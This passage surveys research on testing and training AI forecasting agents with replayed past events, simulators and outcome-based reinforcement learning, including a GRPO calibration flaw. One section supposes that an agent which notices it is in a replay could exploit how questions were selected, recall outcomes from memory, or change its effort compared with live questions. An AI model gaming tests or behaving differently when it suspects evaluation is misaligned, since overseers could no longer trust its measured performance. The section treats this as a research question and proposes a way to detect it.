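One ALFWorld run shows how a simulator can seem to work and still be wrong. The agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the object were now in place, and its later responses were consistent with that error, so the agent appeared to finish the task. Trace2Env correctly left the object where it was, and the agent then found the right command, "move". An agent trained with the prompted model as its simulator would be rewarded for a command that does nothing in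 the real game. Long and colleagues didn't train agents this way, so their results don't measure how much harm it would do.

These games have fixed rules and no rivals, so they are much easier to simulate than a market. Trace2Env is also limited to what can be inferred from the recordings. If they include no case of a large Spanish bicycle maker responding to a newcomer, its simulation of that response will be a guess.

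#### The problem of other people's choices

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can predict a world in which several people act at once. They trained language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. When the best model saw every player's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time. When it saw only one player's orders, its accuracy fell to 20.8% overall and to 1.8% in the phases when armies move and fight. The 1.8% was about the same as assuming that the other players did nothing. A model almost five times the size of the smaller one did hardly any better overall.

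The models also predicted effects that didn't exist. In some tests, the researchers changed one player's orders in a way that made no difference to the next board. When the trained models weren't given the other players' orders, they still predicted a different board in more than half of these cases. A simulator with this fault could wrongly attribute a change in the bicycle maker's fortunes to entering Spain, when the change came only from predicting different behaviour by rivals.

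Using such a simulator to choose a plan can magnify the simulator's errors. Ni and colleagues had an agent consider up to ten sets of orders and pick the one the model rated best. With more options, the predicted gain rose, but the real gain did not. The highest rating often goes to the plan with the most favourable error, as it does when someone picks the best of 100 trading strategies. If the bicycle maker compared ten ways of entering Spain like this, it might choose the one for which the simulator had made rivals too passive.

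Simulated experience can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to copy the orders from successful games. Its success rate was 47.5% after training on 1,000 real games and 43.0% after training on 1,000 simulated ones. Training on both sets raised the rate to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from 2,000 real games, but training on 2,000 simulated games alone gave 47.5%.

The researchers could check all this because a program can apply Diplomacy's rules to any set of orders. They also trained models on trades from Polymarket, where no such program exists and nobody can verify the effect of a trade that never took place. A simulator of the Spanish bicycle market would have the same limitation.

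### Worlds that can be saved and branched

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to help analysts judge how history would have differed if someone had acted differently. Because nobody can rerun real history, the programme tested hundreds of people on complex simulations. In a computer game, a researcher can save a position, try each option from there and compare the results.

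*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival civilizations over hundreds of turns. The researchers copy a saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the game continue. They can then score forecasters on how well they predict the effects of the change. They also suggest rerunning the same position many times with different random numbers. They could then compare a 70% forecast with how often the event happens across the reruns, whereas real history has only one outcome.

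Skill at forecasting the game seems related to skill at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, Brier scores for ordinary forecasts in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The researchers made no such comparison for the questions about changes, which they present only as demonstrations. The game is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer opponents follow fixed rules.

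#### When a better score leads to a worse end

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, used branching to test whether the current score in a game predicts the final result. Their program, CivHarness, saves a Freeciv position, has the game's built-in players continue it to the end several times, and takes the average final score as the position's value. They call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score has the lower value. This happened in 26% of pairs in Freeciv, and in 8% to 68% across eight strategy games. In Freeciv the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last, as investments had less time to raise the score.

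Five leading language models picked the better position in only 26% to 34% of trap pairs, where guessing would get 50%, but in about 80% of the other pairs. Warning them that scores can mislead barely helped. Liu, Che and colleagues then trained a small model on the outcomes of the continued games, and it got 77.5% of the trap pairs right. On an unfamiliar set of rules it got 59.2%, so only part of what it learned carried over.

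They also used this model's judgments as a reward for training an agent to play. With 80 turns left, the agent's final score improved by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.0 when the reward was the final score alone. The advantage almost disappeared over the full 120 turns, where the best agent trained with the model's judgments scored 23.4 points, compared with 23.3 for one trained on the current score.

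The bicycle maker could face a similar problem, because entering Spain would mean paying for a warehouse and staff in the first year, before many sales came in. A test that scored the firm's profits after six months would favour staying out, even if entry paid off by the third year. A business game could branch from January 2023, play out both choices for three years and score each. The scores would depend on how the game's designers had programmed Spanish customers and rival firms to behave.

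## How is an agent trained on outcomes that are already known?

Most of the tests described so far leave the model as it was. A developer can also use a replay to change the model, by rewarding forecasts that turned out well. One training step goes like this:

1. The program places the agent at a forecast date and gives it a question whose outcome is on record but hidden from the agent.
2. The agent attempts the question several times from scratch. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. One may look for opinion polls and end at 60%, while another looks for similar cases in the past and ends at 80%.
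3. The program scores each attempt against the outcome. The outcome reward is usually the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly, which makes the words of the better attempts more likely next time and those of the worse attempts less likely.

Those words include the search queries, the reasoning and the final probability, but not the articles the agent read, because the agent didn't write them.

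Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for users of the company's model-training service, gives a simple example in which the model does no searching. The model gets a question about a prediction market and a few summaries of reference material available on the forecast date, and answers with a probability. Each step uses 16 questions and 32 forecasts per question. Over 128 steps, Qwen3.8-27B went through 1,024 training questions twice, and its Brier score on later events improved from 0.200 to 0.171. GLM-5.3 improved from 0.205 to 0.153. Always answering with the share of "yes" outcomes in the training questions would have scored 0.229. These figures are converted from the guide's, which are 1 minus the Brier score.

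Qwen's score reached 0.174 halfway through training, worsened to 0.193 by step 96 and then recovered. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the test had only 256 questions and several can come from the same event.

### Why the score rewards true belief

Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening and the model states p. Its average Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is the penalty for stating anything other than the true chance. In the earlier 70% example, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, and stating 100% adds 0.09, for a total of 0.30. Training that lowers the average score therefore moves the model towards 70%.

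A reward for being on the correct side of 50% would lack this property, since it is the same for a forecast of 51% as for one of 100%. Xu and colleagues report that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers improved both accuracy and calibration.

The formula describes averages, but each question has only one outcome. An event with a 70% chance happens seven times in ten. When it happens, a forecast of 100% gets no penalty and a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09, so the training step pushes the model towards overconfidence. The other three times, the penalties are 1 and 0.49, which corrects the overconfidence.

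The average advantage of 70% over 100% reaches twice its standard error after about 37 independent questions of this kind. Separating 70% from 80% equally well takes about 340 questions. More attempts at the same question don't help, because they all share one outcome.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise among the main difficulties of training forecasters, along with the shortage of similar events to learn from. It also warns that a model can earn reward on forecasting questions without reasoning well. Random guesses are right half the time on yes/no questions but almost never on mathematical problems.

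The score also covers the whole attempt. If an agent runs ten searches, nine of them useless, and then scores well by luck, training makes all ten more likely. It takes many questions for training to favor the useful searches over the useless ones.

One way to reduce the noise is to train on the market's price instead of the outcome, as Levy did. If the price is 65%, the model is trained on that number every time rather than on a 0 or a 1. But if the true chance is 70%, the model also learns the market's error, and more data won't remove it. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between these two rewards as trading variance for bias.

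### Comparing attempts within a group

Raw scores from different questions are hard to compare. When something happens that nobody expected, even the best attempt scores badly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that became popular for mathematics, deals with this by comparing each attempt only with the other attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is

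Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation does harm, but subtracting the mean does not, because it changes every attempt's reward by the same amount. Suppose again that the true chance is 70%, and four attempts state 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. In the table, the first two columns of numbers show rewards with only the mean subtracted. The last two show averages over the two possible outcomes, weighted 70% and 30%.

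| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average without dividing | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.22 | +0.33 | −0.053 | −0.71 |
| 60% | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.028 | +0.07 |
| 80% | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.028 | +0.34 |
| 90% | +0.13 | −0.32 | −0.003 | +0.29 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, training encourages 60% and 80% equally, as it should, since they are equally far from 70%, and slightly discourages 90%. With the division, it encourages 90% about four times as strongly as 60%. This happens because the four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 when the event happens and 0.25 when it doesn't, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence when the event doesn't happen relative to the reward for it when the event does.

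Bereket and Leskovec (2025) discovered this problem for yes/no outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In their simplest experiment, each question belonged to one of 20 categories with a hidden rate of "yes" answers, and a tiny model learned to state a probability for each category. With standard GRPO, it stated 99%, the highest available probability, for every category with a rate above half and 1% for every category below half. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

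They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on real biological experiments to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration. Two other training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation also produced well-calibrated models.

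Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. Let q(k) be the true chance of answer k given the evidence the agent has found. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the attempts' scores if k turns out to be correct, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a large group, standard GRPO pushes the model towards

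target(k) = [q(k) / (σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σⱼ + ε)].

The target equals the true chance only if all the σ values are the same. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and σ is 0.1 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". Ignoring ε, "yes" gets a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7 and "no" gets 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target for "yes" is 7/(7 + 1.5), or about 82%.

The target also moves as the model approaches it. If the attempts cluster tightly around a probability p, the spreads of the Brier scores for "no" and "yes" are in the ratio p to 1 − p. With a true chance of 70%, a model whose attempts cluster at 70% gets a target of about 84%. Once they cluster at 84%, the target rises to about 93%, and once they cluster there, it rises to about 97%. Bereket and Leskovec describe the same feedback loop, which explains why their tiny model reached 99%.

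With more than two answers, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same evidence. That isn't true of agents that do their own searching, so the formula gives the direction of the distortion but doesn't predict it exactly.

Bereket and Leskovec had trained only with a logarithmic score. Ye and colleagues trained some agents with that score and others with the Brier score, and the division made the forecasts worse in both cases. With the Brier reward, the agent scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, where lower is better. Some of this gap came from broken output, because the agent trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188 and the other gave 3. A gap remained when the researchers compared only usable answers. The two agents' top answers were correct about equally often,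 but the one trained with the division was overconfident. Leaving out the division fixes the problem, and several earlier projects had already done so.

### AlphaBet: learning to search as well as to forecast

In the Thinking Machines example, the model learns only to judge evidence that someone else has collected. Much of the earlier work on outcome rewards has the same limit, including *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains a model on questions with articles already attached. AlphaBet, the method in Ye and colleagues' paper, instead trains one agent to do both the research and the forecasting.

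The agent works in Forecast-Dojo and starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released on 28 July 2025. The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, so the outcomes can't have been in the model's original training data. Each event has several forecast dates, which gives 3,965 dated tasks. The agent attempts each task 16 times. The reward for each attempt is its negative Brier score, minus a penalty if the answer is badly formatted or the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. Running 120 training steps takes about 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 graphics chips, while the events took seven months.

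The same outcome can be used to score forecasts made on several dates, even if the forecasts differ. Suppose a bill passes in December. The evidence may have supported a 30% chance of passage in September and an 80% chance in November. Both forecasts are scored against the same result, and over many events an agent scores best by giving the probability that the evidence supports on each date. But the scores for one event all depend on the same outcome, which is partly chance, so 3,965 tasks provide much less independent feedback than 3,965 separate events would.

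Ye and colleagues tested the agent on 230 later Forecast-Dojo events, which closed between March and May 2026, and on 343 FutureX questions from the same months. FutureX is normally a live benchmark of questions about upcoming events, but here the agents answered them in a replay, using the same news archive. Most questions have more than two possible answers. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared differences across all the possible answers to a question, so it runs from 0 to 2.

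| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates and a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
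| AlphaBet, several dates, no notebook | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort, untrained | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought a mid-sized open model roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, but the model still did worse than the market. In their Forecast-Dojo results for the same 230 events, Ye and colleagues report that market prices had a Brier score of 0.498 and an accuracy of 64.5%.

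The same environment also supports training by imitation. In the Forecast-Dojo paper, a small Qwen model learned to copy a larger Qwen model's research and forecasts on the same 1,028 events, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. This large improvement brought it only slightly past the score for giving every answer an equal probability. The imitation and outcome-reward experiments started from different models, so we can't tell from these results whether outcome rewards work better than imitation.

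#### Several dates or one

To find out whether the extra dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained another agent on the same 1,028 events with only one forecast date for each. They spread these dates evenly over the early, middle and late parts of the events' lives, and gave both agents the same number of attempts per training step. On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The gain was largest for forecasts made long before the event closed:

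| Time until the event closes | Gain in Brier score from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Up to 3 days | 0.017 |

This is encouraging for long-horizon judgment, but the horizons are short, with half of the test forecasts made within six days of the close. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of revisiting an event from the benefit of practising on almost four times as many different tasks. Training a third agent on one date from each of 3,965 events would help to separate the two. On FutureX, the gain from training on several dates was only 0.012, small compared with the margins of error.

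#### Better evidence or better use of it

An agent can improve by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score is the sum of a loss from evidence it didn't find and a loss from misjudging what it did find. A reward based on the final forecast depends on the total, so training on it could reduce either loss.

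To see which had changed, they saved the articles that the untrained agent and AlphaBet each collected for the same tasks. They then asked four models that couldn't search to forecast with each set of articles and with none.

| Model reading the articles | Untrained agent's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
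| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of these models came from other companies, so AlphaBet must have learned to find articles that are useful in general. But even when both were given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement in this experiment came from using evidence better.

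Even that advantage comes only partly from better reading. AlphaBet also scored 0.035 better than the untrained model when neither had any articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for giving every answer an equal chance, so it must have been too confident about questions it knew little about. Training seems to have made the model more careful, which accounts for over half of AlphaBet's advantage when both models have articles.

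Together, the articles and their use explain a gain of 0.074, out of a difference of 0.105 between the full agents. Some of the rest may be due to answer format, because the main test gave an unusable answer the worst possible score, 2, while this test treated it as giving every possible answer an equal chance.

#### Why the notebook didn't help

In one version of AlphaBet, the agent records its current assessment, the evidence for it and any open questions in a notebook at each forecast date, and can read the notebook at the next date. The version without a notebook did slightly better on every measure. (Neither version used a notebook on FutureX, where each question has a single forecast date.) The differences are small, so it is safer to conclude only that the notebook brought no visible benefit. Training with the notebook also took about 2.3 times as long per step.

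Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward is the reason. Suppose the agent notes on 1 March that a court will rule on 20 March, and the note helps it make a good forecast on 15 March. The reward for that forecast goes to what the agent wrote on 15 March, not to the note. Notes can therefore improve only by accident. Passing later rewards back to earlier notes might solve this, but the researchers haven't tried it.

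Untrained models don't gain much accuracy from notebooks either. In the Forecast-Dojo tests, a notebook improved the Brier score for six of twelve models and worsened it for the other six. The notebook did reduce the cost of a forecast by 8% to 33% for the five commercial models, mostly because they repeated less of their earlier research.

### Training on live events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on events that haven't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, a program collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. It draws about 2,000 candidates from 72 websites and keeps 500. The agent searches the live web and attempts each question four times, and the program stores the attempts. At 20:30 the following day, the program looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored attempts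 and updates the model.

Because the outcomes haven't happened yet, the builders don't need an archive, a filter or a model with an old knowledge cutoff. The agent also practises with the same live search it will use later.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model after every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day, and the trained models did better than the originals on most subjects. The trained models also improved on a separate daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes/no questions. But the agents could look up prediction markets and betting odds, so they may have partly learned to find the odds and copy them, a question Han and colleagues leave open.

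Live training is slow. FutureWorld makes one update a day, so 120 steps like AlphaBet's would take about four months instead of 62 hours, even with a one-day horizon. If outcomes took three months and each round had to wait for the previous one, eight rounds would take two years. A developer could start new rounds without waiting, but each outcome would then score attempts by a months-old version of the model. Live training is therefore practical mainly for questions that resolve quickly, which require the least long-term judgment.

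Missing outcomes also waste work. Over five days, the program couldn't find an outcome at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of the questions, because a website published the result late or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard these questions. If that rate held for all eight days, they discarded about 1,430 of the 4,000 questions, along with some 5,700 attempts. Checking again a day or two later would recover some of these questions.

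The discarded questions may also differ from the rest. If delays and cancellations are more common when something goes wrong, the agent gets less practice with surprises. A replay avoids most of this loss because its builder can wait for the results before starting training.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Another way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to train without them. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that outcomes are too slow and too noisy to train on. In 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions, they found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. In their method, a second language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the agent's work without access to the outcome. It checks, for example, whether the searches addressed what was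 still uncertain and whether new evidence justified each change in probability. A stage with an invented fact gets the lowest reward, −1.

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way improved its score (lower is better) from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where the human benchmark was 0.134. These are good results for a model of that size. But Chai and colleagues didn't train the same model on outcomes, so they can't show that grading the reasoning works better than training on outcomes. Thirty questions are also too few to establish that reasoning errors make no difference, especially when forecasts are judged only by whether they were on the correct side.

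They prove that grades have the same average effect as outcomes but give a less noisy signal, provided that the grades are calibrated, meaning that they match the reward the agent could expect from the outcome. A developer needs resolved questions to check whether a language model's grades are calibrated.

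## Do scores on past events match scores on live ones?

Developers who tune or train agents in a replay rely on it to measure which agents are better. If one agent beats another in the replay, it should usually also win on events that haven't happened yet. An agent's replay and live scores can differ, because one set of questions may be harder. Few researchers have directly checked whether replay rankings hold on live questions.

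### Two direct comparisons

Chai and colleagues tested five forecasting methods on 61 questions that resolved between January and early April 2026, using Agentic Time Machine, which filters later information out of live search results. They compared the scores with the same methods' scores on the live FutureX leaderboard for a week in May that had 56 events. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and the researchers concluded that the replay is a reliable stand-in for live tests.

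That figure comes from 11 points, but these are repeated replay runs of only five methods, each with a single live score. Four of the five use the same model, GPT-5.4. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Method | Average replay score | Live score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 agents that plan, research and combine | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-5.4 runs | 36.8 | 42.1 |
| Majority vote of three GPT-5.4 runs | 36.0 | 45.3 |
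| Single GPT-5.4 agent | 33.1 | 43.2 |
| Single Kimi-K2.5 agent | 27.1 | 38.3 |

The best and worst methods are the same in both columns, but the vote of five fell from second place to fourth. The correlation is 0.89, but with only five methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.99. Without Kimi-K2.5, the correlation drops to 0.58. The comparison suggests that a replay can identify a much weaker agent, but it is poor evidence that a replay can rank similar agents correctly.

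One week of live results also measures skill imprecisely. MiroFlow, a rival system, came first on FutureX in the last week of April and tenth a week later. If half the variation in a week's live scores were luck, even a perfect replay would correlate with them at only about 0.71, so a low correlation wouldn't prove that the replay was faulty. A high correlation may also be partly chance when it comes from only five methods.

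The other comparison comes from the first edition of Bench to the Future. Wildman and colleagues report that its results were "comparable" to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. FutureSearch later said the check showed that replay rankings tracked live rankings. That edition had only 299 questions, many of them related, so it is more reliable for a rough ranking than for a fine-grained one.

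### From the replay to live tournaments

A system tuned on past events can do very well on live ones. FutureSearch does most of its development on BTF-3 and treats live tournaments as the final test. When it described this approach, its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's Summer 2026 FutureEval tournament for bots. FutureSearch (2026) later listed it as second of 284, 20 points behind a leader with about 5,800. In MiniBench, a smaller Metaculus contest that runs every two weeks, the bot won three of 11 rounds between June and October, and its worst finish was 17th.

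However, these results are for the finished system, so they don't show which of the changes that helped in the replay also helped live. A live season has too few questions to test each change separately. FutureSearch's comparison of two agents on 1,810 replayed questions has a margin of error of about 0.003. The spring 2026 FutureEval season had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus, so the margin would be about 0.007 if scores varied as much there. An improvement of 0.005 would be detectable in the replay but not in a live season of that size.

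Some gains in a replay will also be false, just as the best of 100 unskilled trading strategies looks good by luck. If a developer tries 20 useless changes, each with an independent margin of error of 0.003, the best will seem to improve the score by about 0.003 on average. FutureSearch accepts that a team can overfit to a benchmark it keeps using, and says this is why it relies on tournaments that other people run.

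A real gain may depend on the model or on how far ahead it forecasts, so a test on one model or horizon can be misleading about others. FutureSearch switched some models from its own harness to the agent software that each model's developer supplies. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009, at about four times the cost. For Claude Opus 4.8, the switch made no clear difference at high effort and worsened the score by 0.007 at maximum effort. That loss came from forecasts made 60 days ahead, where the Brier score was 0.154 with the supplied software and about 0.144 with FutureSearch's own. Forecasts made 30 days ahead showed no difference.

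### Many questions about few events

FutureSearch calculates its margins by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent. If one event settles several questions, the true margin is wider. For n questions in equal groups of m, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Take 100 questions in ten groups of ten, such as ten questions on each of ten elections, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They carry as much information as 100/5.5, or about 18, independent questions, and the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as it would be for 100.

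Writing more questions about the same ten elections barely helps. A set of 100 questions on each election has 1,000 questions in total but is equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. A set of the same size with ten questions on each of 100 elections is equivalent to 182.

When questions are related, the wrong forecaster can also score highest, as in the example of the gamble on the US election. Paleka and colleagues make this effect precise with a hidden coin toss that sets the bias of a second coin. The second coin lands heads two thirds of the time if the hidden toss was heads, and one third of the time if it was tails. One forecaster doesn't know the hidden result and honestly gives every flip of the second coin a 50% chance of heads. Two others gamble on the hidden result, one always stating 67% and the other 33%.

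On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the gambler who guessed right scores about 0.222, the honest forecaster 0.25 and the other gambler 0.333. (Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which gives the same order.) Over a long run of flips, one of the gamblers will almost certainly get the best score, yet each gambler's expected score is 0.278, worse than the honest forecaster's. A developer who tests many agents and keeps the top one will therefore likely choose one whose view of the world happened to suit the test period.

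People sometimes do this deliberately. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning, instead of the chance that each answer was right. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models do this too, and point out that the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But an agent can benefit without any strategy if, for example, it always expects negotiations to fail and the replay covers a period when they did.

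Testing agents on other periods exposes these gambles, but Paleka and colleagues add that both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must change. If two tests start before the same election, one lucky guess about the result can help in both. In the coin example, a forecaster who always bets on heads has a 1 in 16 chance of being right in four separate periods.

### How the future can differ from the replayed period

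Even a large set of unrelated questions comes from a particular stretch of time. Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of bill passed during the replayed period, and an agent gives each such bill a 20% chance. Its average Brier score is 0.16. If the government changes and 40% now pass, the same forecast scores 0.28 on average. Even a forecaster who knew the new rate would score 0.24, because outcomes are now harder to predict. The remaining 0.04 comes from using the old rate. The agent was perfectly calibrated in the replay, but it now does worse than one that always says 50%, which would score 0.25.

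The experts who reviewed Opus 4.6's forecasts for Liptay and colleagues found that the agent sometimes relied too strictly on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them. A replay can test for this only if it includes such disruptions. Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the Covid-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the world at once, so more questions from an ordinary year wouldn't prepare a developer for it.

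The mix of questions can change the ranking even if the agents and the events stay the same. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance, using a score where lower is better. Forecaster A predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the toss-ups, and scores 0.125. Forecaster B has no special skill on the rare events but improves its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, so it averages about 0.099 and wins. If rare events made up 90% of the questions, A would win with 0.025 to B's 0.058.

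Real question sets often cover topics unevenly. In the ForecastBench data that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were on security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of conflicts and followed two templates. Questions from Polymarket lean towards sport and cryptocurrency. ForecastBench is a live benchmark, so using live questions doesn't by itself make a test representative.

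Mistakes in the recorded outcomes can also change which agent looks best. Paleka and colleagues consider a logarithmic score and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They find that if 3% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, an agent does best by never giving a probability below about 6% or above about 94%. A replay with more such mistakes than the live test would favour overcautious agents.

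Agents may also have different sources live than in a replay. A live agent that finds the current market price can copy it and match the human crowd without forecasting skill. If the replay's archive doesn't include that price, the agent can't do this and may rank lower. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the price to every agent and measuring how much each improves on it.

People can react to a live forecast and change the outcome, but they can't change an event that has already happened. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's open problems. Suppose a port operator reads that a strike is 70% likely and settles with the union, so the strike doesn't happen. The forecast was useful, but it gets a poor Brier score of 0.49. If many people use similar agents, the agents' forecasts could also move the market prices that researchers compare them with.

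### Do agents notice that they are in the past?

An agent can detect that it is in a replay if every source stops on the same day or a page returns a notice that access is restricted. The agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, can also contradict the pretended date. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude chat service that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. In a replay set in December 2024, an agent with that prompt would learn about a later event and have a reason to doubt the date.

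An agent that notices a question is about the past could exploit the way the questions were chosen, as with the question about the Queen's hundredth birthday. It could also search its memory for the outcome, or put in more or less effort than it would on a live question. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In ivy0's experiments the model gave no sign of noticing, but an agent can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Paleka and colleagues show that the knowledge would be useful to agents, but they don't show that agents use it.

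A developer could test this by telling some copies of an agent that the date is simulated and others that it is real. If the two groups scored differently on questions that were still open, the cause would be a change in behaviour, since those questions have no outcomes yet for the agent to exploit. If the copies told that the date was simulated scored higher only on resolved questions, hindsight would be the more likely cause.

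### How agents do on live questions

By summer 2026, the best agents were about as accurate as leading human forecasters in live tests. In FutureEval, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 8.9 to 20 points in four seasons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

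A statistical tie doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Metaculus's 95% interval for the spring season runs from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The tie also applies only to the strongest bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and individual professionals took the top four places.

Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a bot called laertes was first on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places. FutureSearch's later standings still have laertes first, with 1,099 points. FutureSearch's own bot had 1,022, between the second- and third-placed humans. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached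 a similar conclusion.

In Metaculus's live comparison for the third quarter of 2024, professionals led the best bots by 11.3 points, a statistically significant gap. Some papers that year had claimed, based on tests on resolved questions, that AI systems could match human forecasters. Those tests used different systems, questions and human forecasters, so the gap doesn't measure how much they overstated AI ability. It is still a good reason to want live confirmation, which developers often provide little of. For example, *OracleProto* (2026), a comparison of test designs, notes that AIA Forecaster added one week of live forecasts to its backtests.

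#### Forecasting the World Cup

Agents compare less favourably with market prices. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. Before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

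All four agents chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so their 416 forecasts provide much less independent evidence than that number suggests. Their returns ranged from −18% to +10%, and all four lost money when they bet against the market. If every bet had been at even odds, the return over 104 bets would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points from luck alone. The most profitable agent could therefore have had no skill at betting.

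The agents also differed in how often they cited the market, with one doing so in 12% of its forecasts and another in all of them. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which tested six models on the same tournament, put a bookmaker's handicap line in every prompt. This gives all the models the same starting point, but makes it harder to tell how much of a good forecast came from the model rather than the bookmaker.

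In a replay, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the leading agents scored about as well as Polymarket's prices, and three scored slightly better. The replay did not necessarily inflate their scores. Only 54 of its questions had a Polymarket price, the models were different, and odds on World Cup matches may be harder to beat than prices in smaller markets. In other replays, including those by Tao and colleagues, agents scored worse than the market.

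### What a convincing test would need

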